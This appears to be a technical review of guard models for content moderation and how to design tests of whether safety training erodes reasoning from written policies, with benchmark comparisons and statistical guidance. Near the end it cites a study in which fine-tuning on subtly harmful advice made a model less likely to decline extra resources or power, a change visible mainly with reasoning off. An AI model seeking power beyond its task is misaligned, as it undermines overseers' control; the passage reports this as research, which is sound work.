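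The test for Shieldstral, a guard model, uses a separate set of 52 narrow categories with different names and boundaries. Each question comes with texts that match it and texts that show a related harm instead, such as a kidnapping when the question is about physical violence, so a model that flags anything harmful does poorly. On this text-only test, Shieldstral has an F1 of 91.3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger guard that reasons before answering, has 94.1.

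Results on a validation set show how the training changed the model. The F1 scores and the share of matching texts flagged come from the report. The share of related harms wrongly flagged is an estimate based on the report's other figures.

| Model | F1 | Matching texts flagged | Related harms wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data only | 61.1 | 46% | About 8% |
| Public and generated data | 84.4 | 95% | About 50% |
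| Final merged model | 88.7 | 86% | About 12% |

Calvi and colleagues present the rise from 61.1 to 84.4 as the effect of the generated data on adaptability. But the model trained with that data also answered "yes" for about half of the related harms, which the data was meant to teach it to tell apart. Always answering "yes" on this set would give an F1 of about 77. The final model, which blends the weights of the two trained models with a little of Mistral's general instruction-following model, is much better at telling the harms apart. The generated data may have taught the distinction while also pushing the scores too high, which the blending then corrected.

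This doesn't show whether safety tuning preserved an ability the model already had. The untuned model in the comparison never answered "yes", but it was a language model without instruction training. Mistral's instruction-following version would be a more informative comparison, but the report doesn't give its score on this test.

Shieldstral's test questions also avoid much of the difficulty of a policy, because they ask only about types of harm. An operator could ask a question that includes an exception, such as "Does this show a graphic injury outside a news report?" The training data for images with text could make such exceptions harder, because they label a combination unsafe whenever either part is unsafe, as GuardReasoner-VL's training data do.

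### Past decisions as a guide

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, give the model a relevant past decision, which they call a precedent, when it judges an image. The precedent contains an earlier image with its caption, the policy, the verdict and the reasons for the verdict.

The model builds its own database of precedents from labelled images. It captions each image, predicts whether the image breaks the policy and explains why. If the prediction is wrong, the model criticises its caption, looks for details it missed and tries again. Only cases with a correct prediction enter the database. For a new image, the system finds the precedent with the most similar image and adds its policy and reasoning to the prompt. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the revised captions and predictions.

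To test adaptation, Yang and colleagues trained on ten categories of harm, then added an eleventh with 16 labelled images. They repeated this with each category as the new one. Their fine-tuned model with precedents reached an F1 of 0.659 on the new category. The same base model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, reached 0.492 when fine-tuned with LlavaGuard's method. Most of the difference came from recall, which was 0.647 for Yang and colleagues' model and 0.359 for the LlavaGuard version.

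Precedents also work without fine-tuning. GPT-4o's F1 across all 11 categories was 0.584 with a prompt listing every policy and its definition, and 0.726 with precedents and 16 labelled images per category. This version leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't erode the model's ability to read policies.

However, the results concern new categories, and the main experiments include no policy swaps. A swap could be particularly problematic for this method because the system selects precedents by image similarity. A news photograph would retrieve the same past decision before and after an operator deletes the news exception, and the old reasoning would then support the wrong verdict unless the operator also updated the database.

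### LPG: compressed reasoning and numbered clauses

Li and colleagues, who also tested DynaGuard by deleting rules, built LPG, a text-only guard meant to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. They have a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write out what the user seems to want, which rules are relevant and whether the conversation breaks them. LPG then learns to replace the first two parts with ten latent tokens, which are vectors the model passes from one step to the next without turning them into words. The verdict is still text, such as "unsafe, policy 3", so an operator can see which rule the guard relied on.

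Several training losses make the latent tokens reflect the policy. One trains the model to use these tokens to reconstruct a summary of the user's intent and the relevant clauses. Another makes the model's internal activations at the start of the verdict resemble those of a teacher model that reasons in words. Removing this second loss lowered accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 20 points. The list of rules also varies between training examples, so the model can't rely on a rule's position.

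On the altered version of DynaBench, LPG-4B is 72.2% accurate, about 9 points above Qwen3-4B and 13 above DynaGuard-4B. By the same kind of estimate as before, LPG-4B flags about 58% of violations and 21% of permitted conversations, a gap of 37 points, compared with 22 for DynaGuard-4B. The larger DynaGuard-8B is nearly as accurate as LPG-4B, at 71.8%.

LPG was trained on DynaBench data, so new benchmarks are a better test of transfer. On PolicyGuardBench, which covers rules for AI agents that use websites, LPG's F1 is 77.9, compared with 77.0 for DynaGuard-4B and 53.5 for Qwen3-4B. Both guards score well above Qwen3-4B, the general model, but LPG's more elaborate training adds little on this benchmark. Li and colleagues' main results don't include LPG's score on the original deletion test.

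### Does written reasoning help?

Song and colleagues found that training a guard model to write out its reasoning made it worse at following policies, while Li and colleagues found that it made the model better at following them. The table compares versions with and without reasoning, using each test's own measure.

| Model | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untuned | PSS | 18.6 | 29.8 |
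| Qwen3-4B, untuned | Correct changes after a deletion | 64% | 82% |
| Guard trained on LPG's data | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| SingGuard | Accuracy under changed rules | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B, first stage | PSS | 64.2 | 46.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage | PSS | 70.3 | 50.9 |

Reasoning helps in every row except those for PolicyShiftGuard, where it lowers scores by almost 20 points. The first-stage result is credible because both versions learned from the same images, policies and labels. The 12-point F1 difference that Song and colleagues report after the second stage is harder to interpret. That stage used RL for the reasoning version and SFT with the pair loss for the other, so the two versions differ in several ways at once.

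Poor rationales in the training data may partly explain PolicyShiftGuard's results, but they can't be the whole explanation. The model that wrote them already knew the correct answer and had to justify it, and the same is true of LPG's rationales.

The content of the reasoning may matter more. PolicyShiftGuard's rationales have three sentences, one each on the image, the policy and the decision. Every prompt contains seven policies with several conditions each, so the model has to find the relevant policy before it writes its one sentence about it. SingGuard checks every active rule in its reasoning, and LPG looks for the relevant rules before deciding, so both write down more of this work.

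Including written reasoning in the answers also changes what SFT rewards. A short answer such as "true | 02" has about five tokens, and the first gives the verdict. In a three-sentence answer, the verdict is a small part of the text, so most of the training goes into reproducing the wording of the explanation. LPG may prevent this because it has separate losses for the verdict and for the activations just before it.

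The starting models also differ. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 had already been trained to reason at length, but PolicyShiftGuard's base, Qwen2.5-VL, had not, and 3,000 short rationales are probably too few to teach it. Images may also make the task harder, because a model that describes an image wrongly may then apply the policy to that description. LPG works only with text, so the evidence is already in words.

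These results suggest that reasoning helps models that already reason well, and that SFT on short explanations is a poor way to teach a model to reason. A useful follow-up would be to repeat Song and colleagues' first stage with a VLM trained to reason, using its own correct reasoning as the target.

Reasoning is slow, which limits its practical value. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B takes about 13 seconds per image with reasoning and 0.1 seconds without it. SingGuard's slow mode takes 7.3 seconds per sample, while its hybrid mode takes 0.7 seconds and is only 0.3 points less accurate when the rules change.

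### Relations between rules and missing context

RuleSafe-VL tests both tasks, but Lu and colleagues ran it on only two guards, LlavaGuard-7B and GuardReasoner-VL-3B. The main evaluations of PolicyShiftGuard, SingGuard, Shieldstral, LPG and the precedent method don't include either task. At most, they require a guard to name the category or clause that the content breaks, which is part of identifying the relevant rules.

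The designs of PolicyShiftGuard and SingGuard suggest that relations between rules could cause problems. In PolicyShiftGuard, each exemption applies only within one category's policy, and a violation in any category blocks the image. In SingGuard's reasoning data, the first rule that applies similarly makes the content unsafe. Under the injury policy, a guard that stopped at rule 1 would block the news photograph without reaching the exception in rule 2. An operator could avoid this by writing the ban and its exception as one rule, but the task would then require less reasoning about how separate rules interact.

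None of these guards has "underdetermined" among its standard answers, and PolicyShiftGuard's training data discourage that answer. The VLMs that describe the images must answer "yes" or "no" from what they can see, and the program treats any fact without a majority as false. If nothing in a wound photograph shows that it comes from a news report, its label is based on the assumption that it doesn't, and the guard learns to block the photograph instead of asking for the missing context.

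Shieldstral's score and SingGuard's confidence threshold both measure how strongly the model prefers one verdict to the other, not whether it has enough context to decide. A model can be confident that a photograph shows an open wound and still lack the fact that decides the case. *SingGuard* acknowledges that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules may lead to inconsistent judgments. Even when the rules are clear, a guard that lacks context has to guess between the two verdicts.

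## How to design a test that can answer the question

Published tests have not settled whether guard training makes models worse at reasoning from written policies, mostly because of flaws that a tester could fix. Some base models could hardly do the task before training, some guards gave answers in a format the scoring program could not read, and most comparisons use a single training run. A better test needs a capable base model, several tuned copies of it that each differ in one respect, and tasks in which only the policy changes.

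### Which models to train

The base model must already be able to apply exceptions and thresholds, or the test can't show whether fine-tuning weakens that ability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is unsuitable because its score on PolicyShiftBench is too close to zero to show a loss. In a pilot, the tester should look for a newer VLM and a set of policies easy enough that the model answers correctly under both policies in a swap about 60% to 80% of the time, so that its score has room to rise or fall.

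The tester then trains three kinds of copy from this exact model:

- The *fixed-policy* copy learns harm labels under one written policy, which appears in every prompt.
- The *varied-policy* copy learns from the same images and the same number of examples, but under many policies that give an image different labels.
- The *control* copy learns a task unrelated to safety in the same answer format, such as judging whether photographs meet a fixed set of guidelines on lighting and focus.

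All three copies should get the same number of training steps, answers of similar length and the same share of each verdict. If the fixed policy forbade most images and the varied policies forbade half, the copy trained on the fixed policy would flag more posts in every test, and the tester could mistake this for a difference in how the copies read policies.

The control copy keeps the tester from blaming safety data for a change that any fine-tuning would cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this kind of control to study how training on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before tuning, 62.3% after training on harmful advice, and 78.6% after training on the same amount of correct advice. About a third of the drop after harmful advice may therefore have nothing to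 do with harmful content. The test had only 35 requests, and the fall from 87.1% to 78.6% is within its margin of error.

If the control and fixed-policy copies both fell equally far below the base model on policy swaps, the likely cause would be fine-tuning on one unchanging prompt and format. The fine-tuned model would still be worse at applying written policy, but the remedy would be to change the training format rather than the safety data. If only the fixed-policy copy fell, the harm labels would be the cause. The varied-policy copy would then show whether the damage comes from safety training in general or from training under a single policy.

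The tester should make each copy twice, once with SFT and once with RL, and save checkpoints throughout training. The tester should then compare SFT and RL checkpoints that are equally accurate on the training policy. Otherwise, RL could look better only because it taught the model less.

The design needs 30 training runs, with five random seeds for each combination of three kinds of data and two methods. The same tests should then be run on every trained copy and the base model, all on the same machine, because Kaplan found that scores for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

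### Eight tasks

An overall score could hide a loss in one ability behind a gain in another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. The following tasks do this for policy reading.

| Task | Example question | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | Does the photograph show an open wound? | Blaming policy reading when the model missed the injury |
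| Rule activation | Does this post report news? | Blaming rule logic when the model missed the purpose |
| Rule relations | How does the news rule affect the ban? | Assuming that a model that decides correctly can also describe the policy |
| Sufficiency | Does the policy settle this case yet? | Counting a lucky guess as a sound decision |
| Policy swap | Is the post allowed under policy A, and under policy B? | Mistaking a fixed standard of harm for policy reading |
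| Rule deletion | Is the post allowed without the rule it broke? | Overlooking a model that reacts to suspicious content whatever the rules |
| Rule reordering | Is the post allowed with the rules in another order? | Mistaking reliance on position for reliance on content |
| Unseen policies | Is the post allowed under a kind of rule absent from training? | Mistaking one learned form of exception for a general skill |

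Testing harm recognition also shows whether the training worked. If the fixed-policy copy doesn't get better at recognizing harm, the tester hasn't made a guard, and a lack of transfer to policy swaps would be uninformative.

The deletion and reordering tasks each need to be paired with another test. A model could pass the deletion task by answering "allowed" whenever a policy looks shorter than usual, so the tester should also delete rules that don't affect the post and check that the verdict stays the same. A model that ignores the policy will pass the reordering task, so a good result there is informative only if the model also passes the swaps.

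Accuracy can be misleading when the order of the rules changes. When Li and colleagues rearranged the rules for GuardReasoner-3B, a text guard, its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but its verdicts were consistent across orders only about 66% of the time. The tester should report both accuracy and consistency.

The swaps should cover every way the rules can relate to each other. In the injury policy, rule 2 lets news posts show graphic injuries, rule 3 lowers the threshold in children's feeds, rule 4 limits the news exception to general feeds, and rule 5 bans private home addresses. A separate small edit can test each relation.

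| Relation | Post | Edit | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Open wound, news, general feed | Delete rule 2 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Threshold | Grazed knee, family album, children's feed | Delete the sentence on children's feeds from rule 3 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Gating | Open wound, news, children's feed | Delete rule 4 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Independent | Open wound, news, general feed, with a home address | Delete rule 5 | Forbidden | Allowed |

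The edits should both add and remove bans, because a test that only added bans would not have shown that SingGuard did not improve on content that no active rule forbade.

To test on unseen policies, the tester can leave one relation, such as gating, out of the varied-policy training. If a copy trained on overrides and thresholds also improves on gating, it has probably learned something about rules in general. Familiar exceptions in new wording would be a much weaker test.

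### Separating masking from erosion

If the fixed-policy copy does worse than both the base model and the control on policy swaps, the tester can check whether the ability has eroded or is only masked by trying several ways of bringing it out. The tester must also try each one on the base model, since a better prompt may help every model equally.

The most direct way is to read the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers instead of the text it writes. For a post *x* and a policy *P*, let

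L(*x*, *P*) = log p(forbidden | *x*, *P*) − log p(allowed | *x*, *P*)

which is positive when the model favours "forbidden". The effect of a swap is L under the blocking policy minus L under the permitting one. Here are three invented models.

| Model | L, blocking policy | L, permitting policy | Effect of the swap | Both verdicts right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Guard A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | No |
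| Guard B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | No |

Both guards would write "forbidden" twice and fail the pair. But the policy affects guard A as much as it affects the base model, and training has only made the guard more likely to write "forbidden". Adjusting its threshold could restore the right verdicts. Guard B shows no evidence of using the policy. The tester should also measure the effect of irrelevant edits, because a model may respond simply to the presence of a word such as "allowed".

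Reading probabilities also makes the test more precise because it removes the random variation between sampled answers. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this cuts the variance of a model's score by two thirds. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, is a poor substitute because it can change the model's behaviour and even increase the variance between questions. But reading probabilities doesn't work for a guard that reasons before its verdict, because the verdict depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written. The tester should instead sample several complete answers to each question.

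Worked examples in the prompt can show a guard what kind of answer the tester wants. They should come from an unrelated policy, such as a library's borrowing rules, so that the guard doesn't learn the test's exceptions from them, and they should include each possible verdict equally often. For the relation task, the tester should rotate which relation the prompt's example uses, to catch a model that only copies it.

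Answers that the scoring program can't read should be reported separately. If 30% of a guard's answers are unreadable and 80% of the rest are right, its accuracy with a readable format could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Counting unreadable answers as wrong gives the lower figure, which would make a base model at 75% look far better than the guard, even though the guard might be more accurate. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured format. They advise testing separately whether models can follow the format, allowing retries and checking the scoring program for errors.

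The last method, the brief retraining on ordinary picture questions described earlier, should also be applied to the base model. If the base model's score on the swaps also rises, it has learned something about the task from the retraining, and a rise in the guard's score is no longer clear evidence of masking.

Guards and base models that can reason before answering also need testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, then measured how often it declined chances to gain more resources or power than its task needed. Its rate differed from that of a copy trained on correct advice by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. A test only in the default mode, with reasoning on, would have missed the change. The experiment measured a model's behaviour towards its own interests, so whether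 reasoning can also hide damage to policy reading is an open question.

If any of these methods improves the fixed-policy copy until it matches the base, its policy reading was masked. If its format recovers but its swap scores stay low under all of them, erosion is the better explanation, though not a certain one, because a prompt the tester didn't try might have worked.

### Baselines for guessing

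Every results table should include a model that always gives the same answer and one that guesses at random. On an evenly split test with two answers, the first gets a Macro-F1 score of 33.3 and the second about 50.

The baselines depend on the number of possible answers. If "underdetermined" is a third answer and each answer is correct equally often, always giving the same answer yields a Macro-F1 of 16.7, and random guessing yields 33.3. Always giving the same answer on a balanced two-answer test also yields 33.3, so that score is easy to misread without a baseline beside it.

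For swaps, the tester should give credit only when both verdicts are right. A constant answer then earns nothing, and random guessing earns 25% on average. The tester should also report the individual verdicts, so that readers can distinguish a model that ignores the policy and always says "forbidden" from one that answers inconsistently.

Separate scores for each kind of case also help expose a model that gives the same answer regardless of the case. When Lu and colleagues supplied missing context, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called nearly everything non-compliant, so it was right in 100% of cases with a child audience and 0.2% of those with a public-safety purpose. The first score alone would make it seem excellent at protecting children.

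### How many cases, policies and training runs

Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The standard methods are old, and free software makes them easy to apply, such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models. According to its documentation, one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

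A score of zero is a good place to see why uncertainty matters. GuardReasoner-VL-3B found none of the 31 override relations in RuleSafe-VL. If its true chance of finding each one were *p*, and the 31 results were independent, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³¹. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.09

so the result is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 independent relations without a single success.

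The 31 results aren't independent, though. The model lists all the relations in a policy statement in one answer, so one bad answer can miss several relations. If the 31 relations carried only as much information as 10 independent ones, the upper limit on the guard's recall would rise to about 26%. Its base model's recall could have been as low as roughly 20%, which is below that limit, so the evidence that the guard does worse would be much weaker.

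#### Detecting a 10-point change

Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because some cases are hard for both. Following Miller, the number of independent cases needed to detect a difference δ is

*n* = 7.85 × *v* / δ²

where *v* is the variance of the difference in score on a single case. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each case is a swap scored right or wrong, *v* = *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of swaps that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

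| Share of swaps on which the models differ (*d*) | Swaps needed for a 10-point change | Swaps needed for a 5-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 621 |
| 30% | 228 | 935 |
| 40% | 307 | 1,248 |

If the tester gave each model a different set of swaps, detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 354 swaps per model. SafeEditBench has 118 usable images, so it can reliably detect only changes larger than 10 points at these levels of disagreement.

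The figures in the table also assume that the swaps are independent. Swaps that share a policy statement aren't, because a model that misreads the statement will probably get many of them wrong. Miller gives the example of a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage. The correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence, so the test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

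If each statement supplies *m* swaps and the score differences within a statement have a correlation of ρ, the tester must multiply the number of swaps by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each statement has 10 swaps and results for the same statement have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs about 640 swaps from 64 statements, instead of the 228 swaps in the table. Each additional picture per statement helps less than the last, and under the same correlation, no number of pictures would be enough with fewer than 46 statements. A benchmark with 24 statements, like RuleSafe-VL, could reliably detect only changes of about 14 points or more. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption and should be replaced with a value measured in a pilot.

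Images create the same problem. PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 cases but only 265 images and 28 policies, so a model that misjudges one image may fail several cases. A statistical analysis should allow for grouping by both image and policy. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends mixed models as one way to separate these sources of variation. It also distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. An operator who plans to edit a policy needs to know the second, because a tester can measure precisely how a guard handles 28 policies and still be unsure how it would handle another.

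#### Variation between training runs

More test cases can't show how much the outcome depends on luck in training. Suppose runs that differ only in their random seed vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run of each kind, the difference between two kinds of training has a standard error of at least

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 16 points, even with unlimited test cases, but five runs of each kind reduce it to about 7 points. To detect a 10-point change after allowing for variation between runs, the tester may need up to twice the number of swaps in the table.

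The real variation could be smaller. When Kaplan repeated two of the fine-tuning runs on Qwen3.5-9B with new seeds, the results differed by about one point or less. Two repeats are too few to rely on for a different model and task, so the tester should measure the variation in a pilot. Li and colleagues report narrow error bars from running each test 15 times, but these cover only the randomness in a trained model's answers.

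#### Showing that nothing changed

Non-transfer means that tuning made little difference, but a small test can easily miss a real difference. The tester should therefore state how large a change is still consistent with the data. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If the guard is 1 point better than the control with a standard error of 2, that range is about ±4.3 points, which is reasonable evidence of non-transfer. With a standard error of 6, the range is about ±10.9 points, so the guard could have gained or lost a substantial amount.

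Kaplan also tested every model twice to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Across 40 models and settings, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. Their 95% intervals wrongly showed a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Running the base model twice on the policy swaps would provide the same check.

With eight tasks and several kinds of training, some differences will look significant by chance, so the tester should choose the main comparison in advance. The best choice is to compare the fixed-policy copy with the control on swaps under unseen policies, because this isolates the effect of harm labels on reasoning from written policy rules.

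### Where the labels come from

Executable rules like those of Song and colleagues let the tester label hundreds of swaps with little effort. The program can also label whether the known facts are enough to decide a case, which their benchmark doesn't test. When a fact is unknown, the program tries every possible value and labels the case decidable only if the verdict stays the same.

Real policies also use terms such as "respectful" and "graphic", which programs can't apply until a person decides what they mean. A test with only executable rules would leave out this part of moderation and might overstate how well guards read real policies. Experts should therefore label the facts, and a second group should use the written policy to judge a sample of posts without seeing the program's answers. Disagreements between this group and the program would show where the program misrepresents the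 policy or where the policy is unclear.

Agreement between experts limits what the scores can mean. If 10% of binary labels are wrong at random, a true 10-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 8 points, and detecting it takes over 50% more cases. People agreed with 88% to 90% of the PolicyShiftBench labels on single cases, but Song and colleagues don't report how often people matched the labels on both sides of a swap. If errors on the two sides were independent, they would do so about 79% of the time, and a model's shift score should be judged against 79% instead of 100%.

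AI models can bias the labels in ways that a high rate of agreement hides. The three VLMs that described images for Song and colleagues agreed unanimously on 97.5% of facts. But each image has about 53 facts, so they still disagreed on more than one fact per image on average, and models with similar training can all make the same mistake. If a model related to the base supplies the labels, its mistakes are scored as correct. The base then gets credit for making the same mistakes. A tuned guard may have stopped making them, in which case it would be marked wrong and seem to have lost ability.

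Expert review is most useful if it also covers cases on which models agree. Lu and colleagues built RuleSafe-VL by sending experts about 1,160 cases with conflicting model judgments. The experts revised or settled the labels of 440 and removed 86. They audited only 300 of the unanimous cases, so they would have missed any error the models shared in the rest.

Using models to select test cases can also distort the results. Suppose a base model and a guard each have a 70% chance of getting any swap right, and the tester keeps only the swaps that the base got right in a first run. On those first-run results, the base scores 100% and the guard about 70%, an apparent 30-point loss even though the two are equally accurate. The tester can avoid this by selecting cases according to the type of rule they test. If a pilot is needed to screen out cases that are too hard, it should use a model from another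 family.

### Whether a guard needs to name rule relations

An operator wants correct decisions, and a guard can reliably allow news photographs without identifying the news exception as an "override". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on their relation task don't mean guards are ineffective at the classification they were trained for. PolicyShiftGuard strengthens this objection to the relation task, because it follows policy changes far better than its base model even though it was never trained to name relations between rules.

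A test should check how a model uses the relations between rules, but it doesn't need to make the model name them. The usual argument for naming them is that correct decisions on a test may not extend to other policies. Switching each of 20 rules on or off gives more than a million possible policies, and a tester can try only a few. Success on those few predicts success on the rest only if the model combines rules as the policy requires. The four edits to the injury policy test the same relations through the model's verdicts. If a guard permits the wound photograph in the children's feed when rule 4 is removed, and forbids it when the rule is restored, the guard is treating rule 4 as a gate, even if it would call the rule something else.

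Having a guard name the violated clause is easier to justify when people need to check its decisions. This is one reason LPG, the guard built by Li and colleagues, does so. The named clause may still be a plausible guess made after the verdict. A tester can check this by deleting the clause from the policy and running the guard again on the same post. If the post breaks no other rule and the guard still forbids it, the clause doesn't explain the verdict.

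The objection is therefore right that the guard's verdicts should count most. An operator needs a guard that applies all four relations correctly, even if it can't name them. The relation task can help locate the cause of wrong verdicts, but a lower score on it is evidence of erosion only if the guard's decisions under changed policies also get worse.
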